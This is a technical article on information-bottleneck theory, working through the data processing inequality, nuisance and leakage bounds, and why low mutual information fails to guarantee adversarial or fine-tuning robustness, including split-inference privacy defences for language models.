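# Does minimising mutual information between inputs and representations guarantee robustness, and when do added loss terms undo the guarantee?

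## What do mutual information, the information bottleneck and robustness mean?

A machine-learning model is robust if it keeps working when its input, the kind of data it meets, or its own parameters change. A neural network turns an input X, such as an image or a prompt, into a series of internal activations and computes its prediction from them. Those activations, or a noisy code made from them, are the network's representation Z. Since about 2016, researchers have tried to make networks more robust by training them so that Z carries little information about X. They usually measure that information as mutual information, a quantity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. They usually justify the approach with the data processing inequality, a theorem that no further processing of Z can recover information about X that Z has lost. The idea began with image classifiers, and some defences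 of language models against harmful retraining now rely on it.

### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X with probabilities p(x),

H(X) = Σ p(x) log(1/p(x)).

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A fair coin has an entropy of log 2, or 0.693 nats (one bit), and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero. The conditional entropy H(X|Z) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after observing Z.

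The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

KL(p || q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)).

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, and it is infinite if q gives zero probability to something that can happen under p.

Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about X that comes from learning Z. There are two equivalent ways to write it:

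I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z) = E_x KL(p(z|x) || p(z)).

The second form is more useful for neural networks, and *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) uses it often. It measures how far the distribution of codes that the network produces for one input x, p(z|x), lies from the distribution of codes over the whole data set, p(z), averaged over inputs. If every input gives the same distribution of codes, the result is zero and Z contains no information about X. Mutual information is symmetric in X and Z, and any reversible transformation of Z leaves it unchanged.

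In a case from *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai, 2020), X is a fair bit, and the encoder copies it into Z but flips it with probability 0.2. For x = 0, Z is 0 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2, while over all inputs the two values are equally common. The KL divergence of the first distribution from the second is 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193 nats. By symmetry, x = 1 gives the same value, so I(X;Z) = 0.193 nats, about 28% of the 0.693 nats in X. Even so, guessing X from Z is correct 80% of the time.

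### The Markov chain and the data processing inequality

A sequence of variables is a Markov chain if each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, describe a classifier with a hidden layer in this way. In the notation used here the chain is

Y → X → Z → Ŷ,

where Y is the true label and Ŷ the prediction. The network computes Z from the input without access to the label, and computes Ŷ from Z without going back to the input. Some architectures violate the second condition. Achille and Soatto point out that in residual networks, where skip connections carry activations past a layer, single layers need not form a chain, although whole blocks still do.

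The proof of the data processing inequality needs one more quantity. The conditional mutual information I(A;C|B) is the mutual information between A and C when B is held at a known value, averaged over the values of B. Like ordinary mutual information, it is never negative. Now let A → B → C be a Markov chain. The chain rule for mutual information allows two expansions of the information that B and C jointly carry about A:

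I(A; B,C) = I(A;B) + I(A;C|B)

I(A; B,C) = I(A;C) + I(A;B|C)

In a Markov chain A → B → C, A and C are independent given B, so I(A;C|B) = 0. The chain rule gives I(A;B) + I(A;C|B) = I(A;C) + I(A;B|C), and I(A;B|C) is at least zero, so I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B). Conditional independence is symmetric in A and C, so C → B → A is also a Markov chain (Tulsiani, 2025, *Information and Coding Theory*), and the same argument gives I(A;C) ≤ I(B;C). The first inequality becomes an equality exactly when I(A;B|C) = 0, meaning C retains all the information B contains about A.

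For the classifier's chain, these inequalities follow:

- I(Y;Ŷ) ≤ I(Y;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). Neither the representation nor the prediction can hold more information about the label than the input does.
- I(X;Ŷ) ≤ I(X;Z). The prediction reveals no more about the input than the representation does.
- I(Y;Z) ≤ I(X;Z). Whatever Z holds about the label, it holds by way of the input.

Suppose the label Y in the small example is a bit that agrees with X 90% of the time. Then I(X;Y) = 0.368 nats. The code and the label disagree with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, so I(Y;Z) = 0.120 nats. As it must be, this is below both I(X;Y) and I(X;Z) = 0.193 nats.

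The theorem does not determine which of I(X;Z) and I(X;Y) is larger. A perfect copy of X has more information about X than the label does, while a constant code has none. The theorem also gives no lower bound on any of these quantities, so a low I(X;Z) limits how much Z can hold about the label but is no evidence that Z still holds what a good prediction needs. All the theorem's terms refer to a single joint distribution. If someone alters the input or the encoder, the altered variables X′ and Z′ form their own chain, but the theorem does not relate I(X′;Z′) to I(X;Z).

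### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, wanted a definition of the relevant part of a signal. Their example was speech. A transcript has an entropy orders of magnitude lower than the sound wave, yet it preserves the words. What counts as relevant depends on a second variable Y, here the transcript, and the method looks for the shortest code for X that preserves information about Y. In the present notation, it chooses the encoder p(z|x) that minimises

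I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y).

The parameter β sets how much a nat of label information is worth in nats of input information. At β = 0 the best encoder sends every input to the same code, and as β grows without limit the code becomes arbitrarily detailed. *On the Information Bottleneck for Stable Variables* (Park, Fahs and Assaad, 2026) explains why values up to 1 are useless. Because I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Z), the objective is at least (1 − β) I(X;Z), which is never negative, and a constant code achieves zero. The threshold above which a non-constant code does better is usually higher than 1. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ it is 1/ρ², and the same formula gives 1.56 for the example above, where the correlation is 0.8.

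Zaidi and colleagues state that flipping the bit at random is the best possible encoder in this example, so the table shows the actual trade-off, in nats.

| Probability that the encoder flips the bit | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Remainder, I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.325 |
| 0.05 | 0.495 | 0.288 | 0.206 |
| 0.2 | 0.193 | 0.120 | 0.073 |
| 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

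Compression loses label information in every row because, in this example, every part of the input is relevant to the label. Suppose instead that an image consists of two independent fair bits, the shape of an object and the colour of the background, and that the label is the shape. A full copy of the image holds 1.386 nats. A code that keeps only the shape holds 0.693 nats and predicts the label just as well.

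Achille and Soatto call a representation sufficient if I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), meaning it keeps all the information X has about the label. A sufficient representation is minimal if no other sufficient representation has a lower I(X;Z). They would call the background colour a nuisance, meaning a variable that affects the input but is independent of the label. For any Z in the classifier's chain, the chain rule gives I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y). As long as Z stays sufficient, the first term is fixed, so further compression can only remove information that does not help to predict the label.

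For real networks, the difficulty is computing any of this. Exact solutions exist mainly for discrete variables and for Gaussian ones. A continuous representation that is a deterministic function of a continuous input generally has infinite mutual information with it, as Park and colleagues note, so an ordinary network does not even have a finite quantity to minimise. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, dealt with both problems by adding noise and replacing the mutual information terms with bounds. For each input, their encoder outputs the mean and covariance of a Gaussian, and Z is a random draw from it. A second network, the decoder, predicts the label from that draw. The training loss is

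cross-entropy of the prediction + β KL(p(z|x) || r(z)),

averaged over the training data, where r(z) is a fixed reference distribution, in their experiments a standard Gaussian. A low cross-entropy guarantees a certain amount of label information in Z. The KL term has the same form as the definition of I(X;Z), with r(z) in place of the true distribution of codes p(z), which is hard to compute. The substitution can only raise the average, so the penalty is an upper bound on I(X;Z), and the bound is loose when r(z) is a poor match for p(z).

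Alemi and colleagues put β on the compression term, so their β is the reciprocal of the one in Tishby and colleagues' formula, and a large value means strong compression rather than weak. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their most accurate models had a KL term of roughly 10 to 100 bits, or 7 to 70 nats. Naming one of ten digits takes 2.3 nats, so even a well-tuned bottleneck may let through several times the information the label requires.

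### Four meanings of robustness

Researchers use "robust" for at least four different properties, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. A guarantee of any of these properties is a proved bound that holds for every change or attack in a stated class, not a good measured result against the attacks someone tried.

**Insensitivity to nuisances.** Achille and Soatto call a representation Z invariant to a nuisance N, such as an object's position or rotation, if I(Z;N) = 0, meaning that Z reveals nothing about N. They also show that when the label is discrete, the input can always be written as a function of the label and a single nuisance independent of it, so the property covers more than these examples. A guarantee here means an upper limit on I(Z;N) for every nuisance, and they prove one in terms of I(X;Z). Like mutual information, this limit concerns the average over the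 data.

Robustness can mean resistance to worst-case perturbations, where an attacker looks for a small change to a particular input that makes the model fail. In *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026) train image classifiers against an attacker who may shift every pixel value by up to 8/255 of its full range. A guarantee would limit the error rate when the attacker chooses the worst allowed change for each image. Takahashi and colleagues instead report accuracy under four known attacks, which is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy because a better attack might lower it.

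**Performance under distribution shift** is how well a model does on data that differ from its training data without an attacker's involvement, such as photographs taken out of focus or in snow. A guarantee would bound the error on every distribution in a stated set, for example all those within a given KL divergence of the training distribution. The usual evidence is accuracy on a benchmark such as CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 common corruptions, including blur, noise and weather effects, to small photographs. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that as the bottleneck in a vision transformer tightened from a ratio of 1.0 to 0.2, accuracy on corrupted images fell from 77.2% to 50.2%. Accuracy on clean images also fell, while resistance to adversarial perturbations was uniformly low at every width. The result is a reason to treat performance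 under distribution shift and adversarial resistance as separate properties, but it does not test the information bottleneck, because the experiment limited the number of dimensions rather than I(X;Z).

**Resistance to harmful fine-tuning** is robustness against an attacker who has the model's weights and trains them further on harmful examples to remove its safety behaviour. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) distinguishes strong resistance, where the model stays below a chosen threshold of harmfulness however many training steps the attacker takes, from weak resistance, where the attack would eventually work but takes more resources than the attacker has. A guarantee of either kind has to specify how the attacker trains. For example, the formal definition in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) covers an attacker who uses gradient descent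 to fit only a new linear layer on top of a fixed linear feature extractor. It mainly requires that the harmful task be harder to learn from the model's features than from the raw input. In recent experiments where the attacker fully controls fine-tuning, the defence in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it, which is closer to weak resistance.

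### The intuition under test

Compression may defend against attacks because a representation that has discarded most of the input leaves an attacker little to exploit. Alemi and colleagues gave an early version of this argument as an intuitive explanation of their experiments on image classifiers. They suggested that because each image maps to a spread of codes instead of a single point, a small, idiosyncratic perturbation has trouble getting through the bottleneck. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) treats the link as background fact, stating when it introduces the bottleneck objective that a lower value indicates better performance and higher robustness. It does not specify there which kind of robustness it means.

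I(X;Z) is defined for one data distribution and one fixed encoder, but an adversarial perturbation or a shift in the data changes the distribution, and harmful fine-tuning changes the encoder. Only insensitivity to nuisances involves neither change, and its bound also follows most directly from the definitions above.

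## What does the data processing inequality prove about a compressed representation?

Compression gives two guarantees. It limits how much information a representation can contain about a nuisance, and how well anyone who sees only the representation can guess a secret about the input. Both follow in a few lines from the data processing inequality, and both hold only while the input and the encoder stay unchanged.

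### The nuisance bound

Let N be a nuisance, such as the colour of the background in a photograph. The encoder computes Z from X alone, so (Y, N) → X → Z is a Markov chain. Achille and Soatto prove that if Z is also sufficient, then

I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y).

The right-hand side is the amount of information Z holds beyond what it needs for the label. The proof has four steps:

1. The data processing inequality, applied to (Y, N) → X → Z, gives I(Z; Y,N) ≤ I(X;Z).
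2. The chain rule splits the left side into I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N), so I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y|N).
3. Y and N are independent, so H(Y|N) = H(Y) and I(Z;Y|N) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z,N). Learning N on top of Z cannot make Y more uncertain, so this is at least H(Y) − H(Y|Z) = I(Z;Y).
4. Z is sufficient, so I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y).

In the earlier shape-and-colour example, a full copy of the image has a bound of 1.386 − 0.693 = 0.693 nats, which is exactly the amount of information the copy contains about the colour. For a code that keeps only the shape, the bound is zero.

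Only step 4 uses sufficiency. The first three steps prove I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y) for any Z. This matters because trained networks are rarely exactly sufficient. For example, a code that copies only the background colour holds 0.693 nats about the image, the same as I(X;Y). The bound I(X;Z) − I(X;Y) would therefore put its information about the colour at zero, although the code reveals the colour completely. The bound I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y) correctly gives 0.693 nats. This bound equals I(X;Z|Y), the input information left in Z once the label is known. *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (2026) proposes compressing this quantity instead of the whole of I(X;Z), which also counts the label information that a classifier needs.

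A variational bottleneck makes the second version computable. Its KL term is at least I(X;Z), and H(Y) minus its cross-entropy is at most I(Z;Y). I(Z;N) is therefore at most the KL term plus the cross-entropy minus H(Y), when all three are averages over the true data distribution. The most accurate MNIST models of Alemi and colleagues had KL terms of about 7 nats or more. With ten equally common digits, H(Y) is about 2.3 nats, so if the cross-entropy is near zero, the bound is at least about 4.7 nats, which rules out very little.

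The bound holds even if Y and N together do not determine X, but it is tightest when they do. Such an N always exists for a discrete label. Achille and Soatto take it to be a uniform random number that picks X from the distribution of inputs with label y. Step 1 then becomes an equality, and the remaining slack is at most H(Y|X), which is zero if the input determines the label. In that case, a sufficient Z is invariant to every nuisance exactly when it is minimal. However, this N is a mathematical device and need not resemble lighting, position or any other factor a person would name.

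Achille and Soatto reject defining a nuisance as any variable N that adds nothing about the label once the input X is known, I(Y;N|X) = 0. If the input determines the label, every variable meets this condition, including the ones that matter.

Since the prediction depends on N only through Z, the data processing inequality also gives I(Ŷ;N) ≤ I(Z;N). If I(Z;N) is small, the nuisance can have little influence on the prediction on average over the data, but a rare value of N could still have a large influence.

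The experiments support the direction of the theorem but do not establish the size of the effect. In *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, Kudo (2025) studied label smoothing, which replaces each hard training label with a mixture of that label and a uniform distribution. Kudo trained image classifiers on photographs partly covered by random handwritten digits, then trained a second model to read the digit from the classifier's penultimate layer. Label smoothing made the digit much harder to read, though accuracy on the photographs did not improve significantly. As Kudo points out, the paper's theory concerns the model's output, but the experiment measured the layer before it. A better decoder might also still recover the digit, so this result is weaker evidence than a bound on I(Z;N).

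A network can perform a task well without compressing its input. In *When sufficiency is insufficient*, Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) trained small networks on tasks with a known optimal answer, such as combining two noisy cues into one estimate, and trained decoders on the hidden layers. The networks had not formed minimal codes and relied on recoding their inputs. The nuisance bound still holds for such a network, but I(X;Z) is too large for the bound to rule out much nuisance information.

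### When the nuisance predicts the label

Step 3 fails if N is correlated with Y, as a spurious cue is. In that case H(Y|N) = H(Y) − I(Y;N), and the same algebra gives

I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y) + I(Y;N).

Suppose the background colour matches the label in 90% of images, so I(Y;N) = 0.368 nats. Even a code that holds only the shape carries 0.368 nats about the background, because shape and background are correlated in the data. If N is a function of X, no sufficient code can carry less. Sufficiency then makes Y and N independent given Z, so the data processing inequality along Y → Z → N gives I(Z;N) ≥ I(Y;N).

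This does no harm when the shape alone determines the label. Kudo calls such a background a redundant factor, meaning it adds no information about the label once the informative factor is known. The example is an image classifier that told cows from camels by their green or brown surroundings. Dropping a redundant factor reduces the information kept about the input without losing any about the label, so compression favours the code that ignores it.

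Compression can reduce robustness when the genuine feature is unreliable. Suppose the shape matches the label in only 80% of images and the background in 90%, with independent errors. A copy of either feature holds 0.693 nats about the input, but the copy of the background holds 0.368 nats about the label and the copy of the shape only 0.193. A bottleneck limited to one of these copies therefore keeps the background. If the background matches the label in only 10% of images after deployment, accuracy falls from 90% to 10%. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021) treats the minimal sufficient features as the robust ones. On these training data, the minimal sufficient features would include the background, because both cues help to predict the label.

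*Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) constructs a more extreme case. One feature has the same relation to the label in every environment. The sign of another feature matches the label in both training environments but is the opposite of the label in a third. The learned predictor relies on the second feature and has an error rate of 100% in the third environment.

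### The leakage bound

The strongest guarantee concerns an attacker who receives Z and tries to work out something private about the input. Let S be a balanced binary secret, for example whether a patient has a condition that half the patients have. Every rule for guessing S from Z is wrong with probability at least

1/2 − √(I(Z;S)/2).

The derivation uses the total variation distance TV(p, q), the largest gap between the probabilities that p and q give to the same event.

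1. Let p₀ and p₁ be the distributions of Z when S is 0 and 1. A guessing rule amounts to a set of codes for which the attacker guesses 1. The guess is correct with probability 1/2 plus half the difference between the probabilities that p₁ and p₀ give to that set. The error is therefore at least 1/2 − TV(p₀, p₁)/2.
2. The overall distribution p(z) is the average of p₀ and p₁, so each of them lies at distance TV(p₀, p₁)/2 from it.
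3. Pinsker's inequality states that TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p‖q)/2) for any two distributions.
4. I(Z;S) is the average of KL(p₀‖p) and KL(p₁‖p). By Jensen's inequality, the average of the square roots is at most the square root of the average, so TV(p₀, p₁)/2 ≤ √(I(Z;S)/2).

With I(Z;S) = 0.02 nats, the square root is 0.1, so the attacker's error rate is at least 0.40, compared with 0.50 for a coin toss. The bound is nearly exact here. An encoder that copies the secret bit but flips it with probability 0.4 leaks 0.0201 nats, and an attacker who guesses that the secret bit equals the code is wrong 40% of the time.

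The result holds for every decoder because step 1 covers every possible set of codes. This includes neural networks of any size. A randomised attacker chooses among decoders at random, so it cannot beat the best of them. The proof assumes no limit on the attacker's computing power, training data or knowledge of the encoder.

The bound is weak because the guaranteed error rate falls with the square root of the leaked information. To guarantee that an attacker is wrong at least 45% of the time, I(Z;S) must be at most 0.005 nats, and for 49% it must be at most 0.0002 nats. Above 0.5 nats the bound guarantees nothing. Bounding I(Z;S) by I(X;Z) is therefore seldom useful, since a code that identifies one of ten equally common digits already holds 2.3 nats. The nuisance bound is tighter if the secret is independent of the label. A code with I(X;Z) = 2.32 and I(Z;Y) = 2.30 can leak at most 0.02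 nats about any such secret. Few trained networks bring I(X;Z) that close to I(Z;Y), so a defender usually has to limit I(Z;S) directly.

*Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory* (Zhang, Noorbakhsh and colleagues, 2024) does this and proves a different bound for attackers who infer a binary attribute from Z. The attacker's accuracy is at most 1 − h/(2 log₂(6/h)), where h is the attribute's remaining uncertainty given Z, in bits. This bound stays informative at high leakage, where the square-root bound gives no useful limit, but it is loose at low leakage. If Z reveals nothing about a balanced attribute, then h = 1 and the bound is 81%, although the attacker can do no better than 50%.

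Combining Pinsker's and Jensen's inequalities is also useful outside privacy. *Adversary-Free Counterfactual Prediction via Information-Regularized Representations* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to predict the way patients would fare under a treatment they did not receive. It uses the two inequalities to bound the extra error on such predictions by a multiple of √I(Z;T), where the treatment T plays the role of the secret. The bound also requires the assumption that Z captures everything that influences both treatment and outcome.

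In any application, Z must stand for everything the attacker sees. If the encoder that flips a bit with probability 0.4 encodes the same bit 100 times with fresh noise, a majority vote over the outputs recovers the bit about 98% of the time. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) accounts for everything the attacker sees in a related problem, reconstructing a training record from a model. The attacker sees every intermediate version of the model's parameters and knows all the other training records and the distribution the records come from. Because the records are independent, the attacker's total information about the target record equals γ, the conditional mutual information between that record and the parameters given the other records. By the data processing inequality, any reconstruction contains at most γ of information about the record.

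Bourne and Allison convert that cap into a minimum reconstruction error. For a record made of m independent Gaussian values of equal variance, γ bits can reduce the best achievable squared error by a factor of at most 2^(2γ/m). One bit can cut the error to a quarter if the record is a single number, but by only about 1.4% if it has 100 values. Real images are far from Gaussian, so the general theorem also needs an estimate of their entropy. Bourne and Allison study DP-SGD, a training method that clips each example's gradient and adds noise. They calculate an upper bound on γ from the noise and sampling schedule before training begins. The resulting error bounds were non-trivial on four image data sets, but a gap remained between the bounds and the errors of strong attacks.

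### Downstream and upstream attackers

The attackers considered so far are all downstream, meaning they receive Z, perhaps with side information, and process it. An upstream attacker changes the input or the encoder before the network computes Z. The inequality limits what anyone can do with Z once it is computed, but a limit measured on the original variables does not apply to altered ones.

| What the attacker does | What changes before Z | What the inequality gives |
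|---|---|---|
| Reads the codes and reconstructs the input | Nothing | A limit set by the information in Z |
| Trains a new classifier on the fixed codes | Nothing | A limit set by what Z holds about the new label |
| Perturbs the input | The distribution of X | No limit from the I(X;Z) measured on clean data |
| Retrains the encoder | The distribution of Z given X | Only the limit set by the information in X |

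In the shape-and-colour example, a code that keeps only the shape holds no information about the background colour. Retraining the encoder to copy the colour can raise that information to 0.693 nats without violating the data processing inequality, because the image already contained 0.693 nats about its background. By the same reasoning, fine-tuning a released model is a downstream attack if it trains only the layers above Z and an upstream attack if it trains the layers below. An adversarial perturbation is also upstream, even though it leaves the encoder unchanged. Determining whether low average information restricts such inputs requires assumptions beyond the inequality.

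### Leakage defences for split models

Split inference fits the downstream case closely. A user's device runs the first layers of a network and sends the activations to a server, which runs the rest. A curious server may try to reconstruct the input from them. *InfoDecom* (Deng, Lu and Duan, 2025) assumes that the server follows the protocol and cannot interfere with inference, so its threat model makes the downstream assumption.

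The data processing inequality implies that deeper layers hold no more information about the input than earlier ones, but they can still hold a lot. *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (2025) finds that depth alone does not protect a vision transformer, because each layer keeps detailed information about the individual image.

Deng and colleagues distinguish defences that add a penalty to the training loss from defences that calculate how much noise to add. They regard the penalties as heuristics without a provable privacy guarantee. Their own method removes the parts of the image most visible to people, trains with a loss that pulls the codes of different images together, and then adds Gaussian noise scaled to a chosen privacy level. The guarantee comes from the noise. The other steps reduce how much noise the method needs, and so how much accuracy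 it loses.

*From Prompts to Responses* (Gu, Ye and Liu, 2026) applies the leakage argument to language models. The user runs the first and last few layers, and a provider runs the middle ones. The provider sees the activations H′ that enter the middle layers and the activations T that leave them, and tries to recover both the user's prompt and the model's response. The defence places a variational bottleneck after the user's first layers and adds its KL term, L_MI, to the training loss.

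The proof is short. T is a deterministic function of H′, so it adds no information about the prompt X. Any reconstruction X̂ made from H′ and T therefore satisfies

I(X;X̂) ≤ I(X;H′) ≤ L_MI.

This bound covers every reconstruction algorithm, but its practical meaning depends on the value of L_MI. Fifty nats would be enough information to identify one prompt among e⁵⁰ equally likely ones. The printed formula sums the terms for a single activation vector, so a bound on a whole prompt has to include the terms for all its tokens.

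The evidence that the defence works comes from attacks scored by BLEU, which measures word overlap from 0 to 1. On financial questions with Llama3.2-3B, the defence cut the strongest attack's score from 0.868 to 0.017, while the score for answering the questions fell from 0.56 to 0.516. The defence was weakest for Qwen2.5-7B on a general instruction data set, where the attack still scored 0.27. It hid the prompt well in that case, with a score of 0.051, but the response scored 0.489.

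The theorem concerns the prompt and does not cover the response, which can still leak. The provider has computed most of the answer itself, so it can feed T into the original version of the model's last layers and read off an approximate response. Gu and colleagues counter this with a separate loss that pushes the user's last layers away from the original ones. The mutual information argument does not support that loss, and in the same Qwen2.5-7B setting an attack of this type scored 0.757 at recovering the response with the defence in place, compared with 0.807 without any defence. A comparison method that relies on a mutual information penalty alone also protected prompts better than responses. Across all nine combinations of model and data set, the strongest attack scored at most 0.046 on its prompts but as much as 0.571 on its responses.

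The proof also assumes that the provider follows the training protocol. During joint fine-tuning, gradients from the provider's layers update the user's first layers, so a provider could alter the encoder by sending manipulated gradients. The threat model excludes such upstream attackers.

Zhang and colleagues consider both types of attacker and need a separate objective for each. Lowering I(Z;S) protects the private attribute. For adversarial images, they train the network to keep mutual information high between the worst-case perturbed input and its representation, which is close to the opposite of compression. On a data set of celebrity faces, they increased the weight on privacy until an attacker's accuracy at inferring gender fell from 81% to 57%. The network's accuracy also fell, from 87% to 71% under adversarial attack and from 91% to 81% on clean images. The experiment does not isolate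 the effect of leakage, because the weight on the adversarial objective dropped from 0.5 to 0.05 over the same settings.

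## Does low average information limit the worst case under attack?

Low average information does not limit the worst case. I(X;Z) can be as low as a perfect classifier allows while an attacker succeeds on every image. The data processing inequality does give a guarantee against perturbed inputs when it is applied to the divergence between the noisy versions of two neighbouring inputs, rather than to I(X;Z).

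### Inputs the data never contain

I(X;Z) is the average of KL(p(z|x)‖p(z)) over the data distribution. An input with probability zero affects neither that average nor p(z), so the encoder can map it to any distribution over Z without changing I(X;Z).

Suppose a classifier for ten equally common digits has a code Z that names the correct digit on every image the data distribution can produce. On any other image, Z names the digit one higher than that of the nearest data image, with 9 becoming 0. Z is sufficient, and I(X;Z) = ln 10 = 2.303 nats, the lowest value any sufficient code can have. By the nuisance bound, Z also holds no information about any nuisance. Yet an attacker who can move an image slightly off the data distribution, perhaps by changing a few pixels imperceptibly, changes the prediction every time.

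The argument also works when the probability is small but not zero. Suppose the encoder behaves badly on a region that has probability η under the data, and let B indicate whether X falls in that region. B is a function of X, so I(X;Z) = I(B;Z) + I(X;Z|B). The part of the second term that comes from outside the region does not depend on what the encoder does inside it. The remaining terms add up to at most h(η) + η ln 10, where h(η) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability η and Z has ten possible values. If one input in a million falls in the region, bad behaviour there can change I(X;Z) by at most 0.00002 nats.

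Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, give an example with two small networks. Each input is a point in the plane. Class 0 lies on a thin strip along the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1/2, and class 1 on a thin strip along the vertical axis, from 1/2 to 1. One network adds the two coordinates and predicts class 1 if the sum exceeds 0.5. The other reads only the vertical coordinate and predicts class 1 above 0.25. If the strips are thin enough to treat as lines, the two networks agree on all the data, so their predictions have the same value under the bottleneck objective. But if noise moves a class 1 point from (0, 0.55) to (0, 0.45), only the first network misclassifies it. Amjad and Geiger conclude that minimising the objective is not enough to select robust networks, and suggest regularisers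 that enforce robustness directly.

To describe an attack in information terms, one has to let the data distribution move. Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, prove that a classifier's error under worst-case perturbations of size ε equals its ordinary error on the worst distribution an attacker can create by moving each input by at most ε. They then define the worst-case mutual information, which is the smallest I(X′;Z′) over all those shifted distributions. For balanced classes, they show that every classifier built on Z has an adversarial error of at least

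1 − (worst-case information + ln 2) / ln(number of classes).

With ten classes, at least 26% of predictions fail under attack when the worst-case information is 1 nat, and at least 48% fail when it is 0.5 nats. The theorem therefore contradicts the intuition about compression, because a representation with too little information cannot support a robust classifier.

High worst-case information is necessary but not sufficient for robust classification. In the digit example, the attacker reduces the information most by perturbing only the odd digits, which makes every code even and leaves ln 5 = 1.61 nats. The bound then gives a minimum adversarial error of zero, but the true minimum is 50%. To classify a digit robustly, the decoder must map both the digit's own code and the next code to that digit, and it can do this for at most five of the ten digits.

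Some measures of robustness also average over the perturbations. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) trains for probabilistic robustness, the probability that a perturbation drawn from a fixed distribution fails to fool the classifier. The paper proves a lower bound on this probability in terms of a KL divergence, and its method gives less weight to the most damaging perturbations than ordinary adversarial training does. A classifier that fails on one random perturbation in a thousand has a probabilistic robustness of 0.999, but an attacker who searches for the failure may find it every time.

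### Recoding the representation or the input

Applying an invertible function T to a representation Z does not change the mutual information I(X;Z) between the input X and the representation. The data processing inequality gives I(X;T(Z)) ≤ I(X;Z), and applying it to the inverse of T gives I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;T(Z)), so the two are equal.

Suppose Z is a number between 0 and 1 with six decimal places, and T reverses the order of its digits. The neighbouring codes 0.500000 and 0.499999 become 0.000005 and 0.999994. A tiny change in the input that used to move the code by one millionth now moves it across almost the whole range. I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) do not change.

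This may not be a defect. A decoder that first puts the digits back in order is exactly as robust as the original. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019), in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*, regard invariance under smooth recodings of the representation as essential, because it would be strange if applying a function to a feature were enough to make it more robust. Amjad and Geiger want a representation that a simple rule, such as a threshold, can turn into a prediction, but the objective assigns the same value to representations that need a much more complicated rule. Both positions seem right to us in their own setting, because a recoding of Z is harmless if the decoder can undo it but harmful if the layers above are fixed or restricted.

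Pensia and colleagues make a more damaging point, that recoding the input can change a representation's robustness without changing its mutual information with the input or the label. Suppose an input has two coordinates, each +1 or −1 according to the label, and the second is then multiplied by 0.001. A code that keeps the sign of the first coordinate and a code that keeps the sign of the second each hold 0.693 nats about X and 0.693 nats about the label. An attacker who can move each coordinate by 0.01 can always flip the second sign and never the first. No decoder can repair this, because the attack happens before the encoder. The information bottleneck scores the two codes equally because mutual information does not depend on the distance between inputs.

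### The information an accurate classifier needs

A defender can't avoid these problems by making I(X;Z) so small that no input can have an unusual code, because an accurate classifier needs too much information. Fano's inequality gives the minimum for a given error rate. For a classifier with a 5% error rate on ten equally common classes, I(X;Z) must be at least about 2.9 bits.

1. Let E record whether the prediction Ŷ is wrong. Once Ŷ and E are known, the label is certain if there was no error, and one of nine remaining classes if there was.
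2. The uncertainty about the label given the prediction, H(Y|Ŷ), is therefore at most h(0.05) + 0.05 ln 9 = 0.199 + 0.110 = 0.308 nats.
3. The label starts with ln 10 = 2.303 nats of uncertainty, so I(Y;Ŷ) is at least 1.99 nats.
4. The data processing inequality gives I(X;Z) ≥ I(Y;Z) ≥ I(Y;Ŷ), so I(X;Z) is at least 1.99 nats too.

A bottleneck can remove everything above this floor but nothing below it, unless the classifier becomes less accurate.

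At the floor of 1.99 nats, the information bound barely limits how far p(z|x) can be from p(z). Pinsker's inequality limits the average total variation distance between them to √(1.99/2), or about 0.998, and this distance can never exceed 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), is tighter for large divergences and gives about 0.93. Under either limit, a code that is almost certain for one input can be very rare overall.

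Better inequalities would not help much, because high accuracy requires a large average distance between p(z|x) and p(z). For an input with label y, consider the set of codes that the classifier labels y. Under p(z|x), this set has an average probability of 0.95, which is the classifier's accuracy. Under p(z), it has an average probability of 0.10, because the classifier assigns each code one of ten equally common labels. The average total variation distance is therefore at least 0.85.

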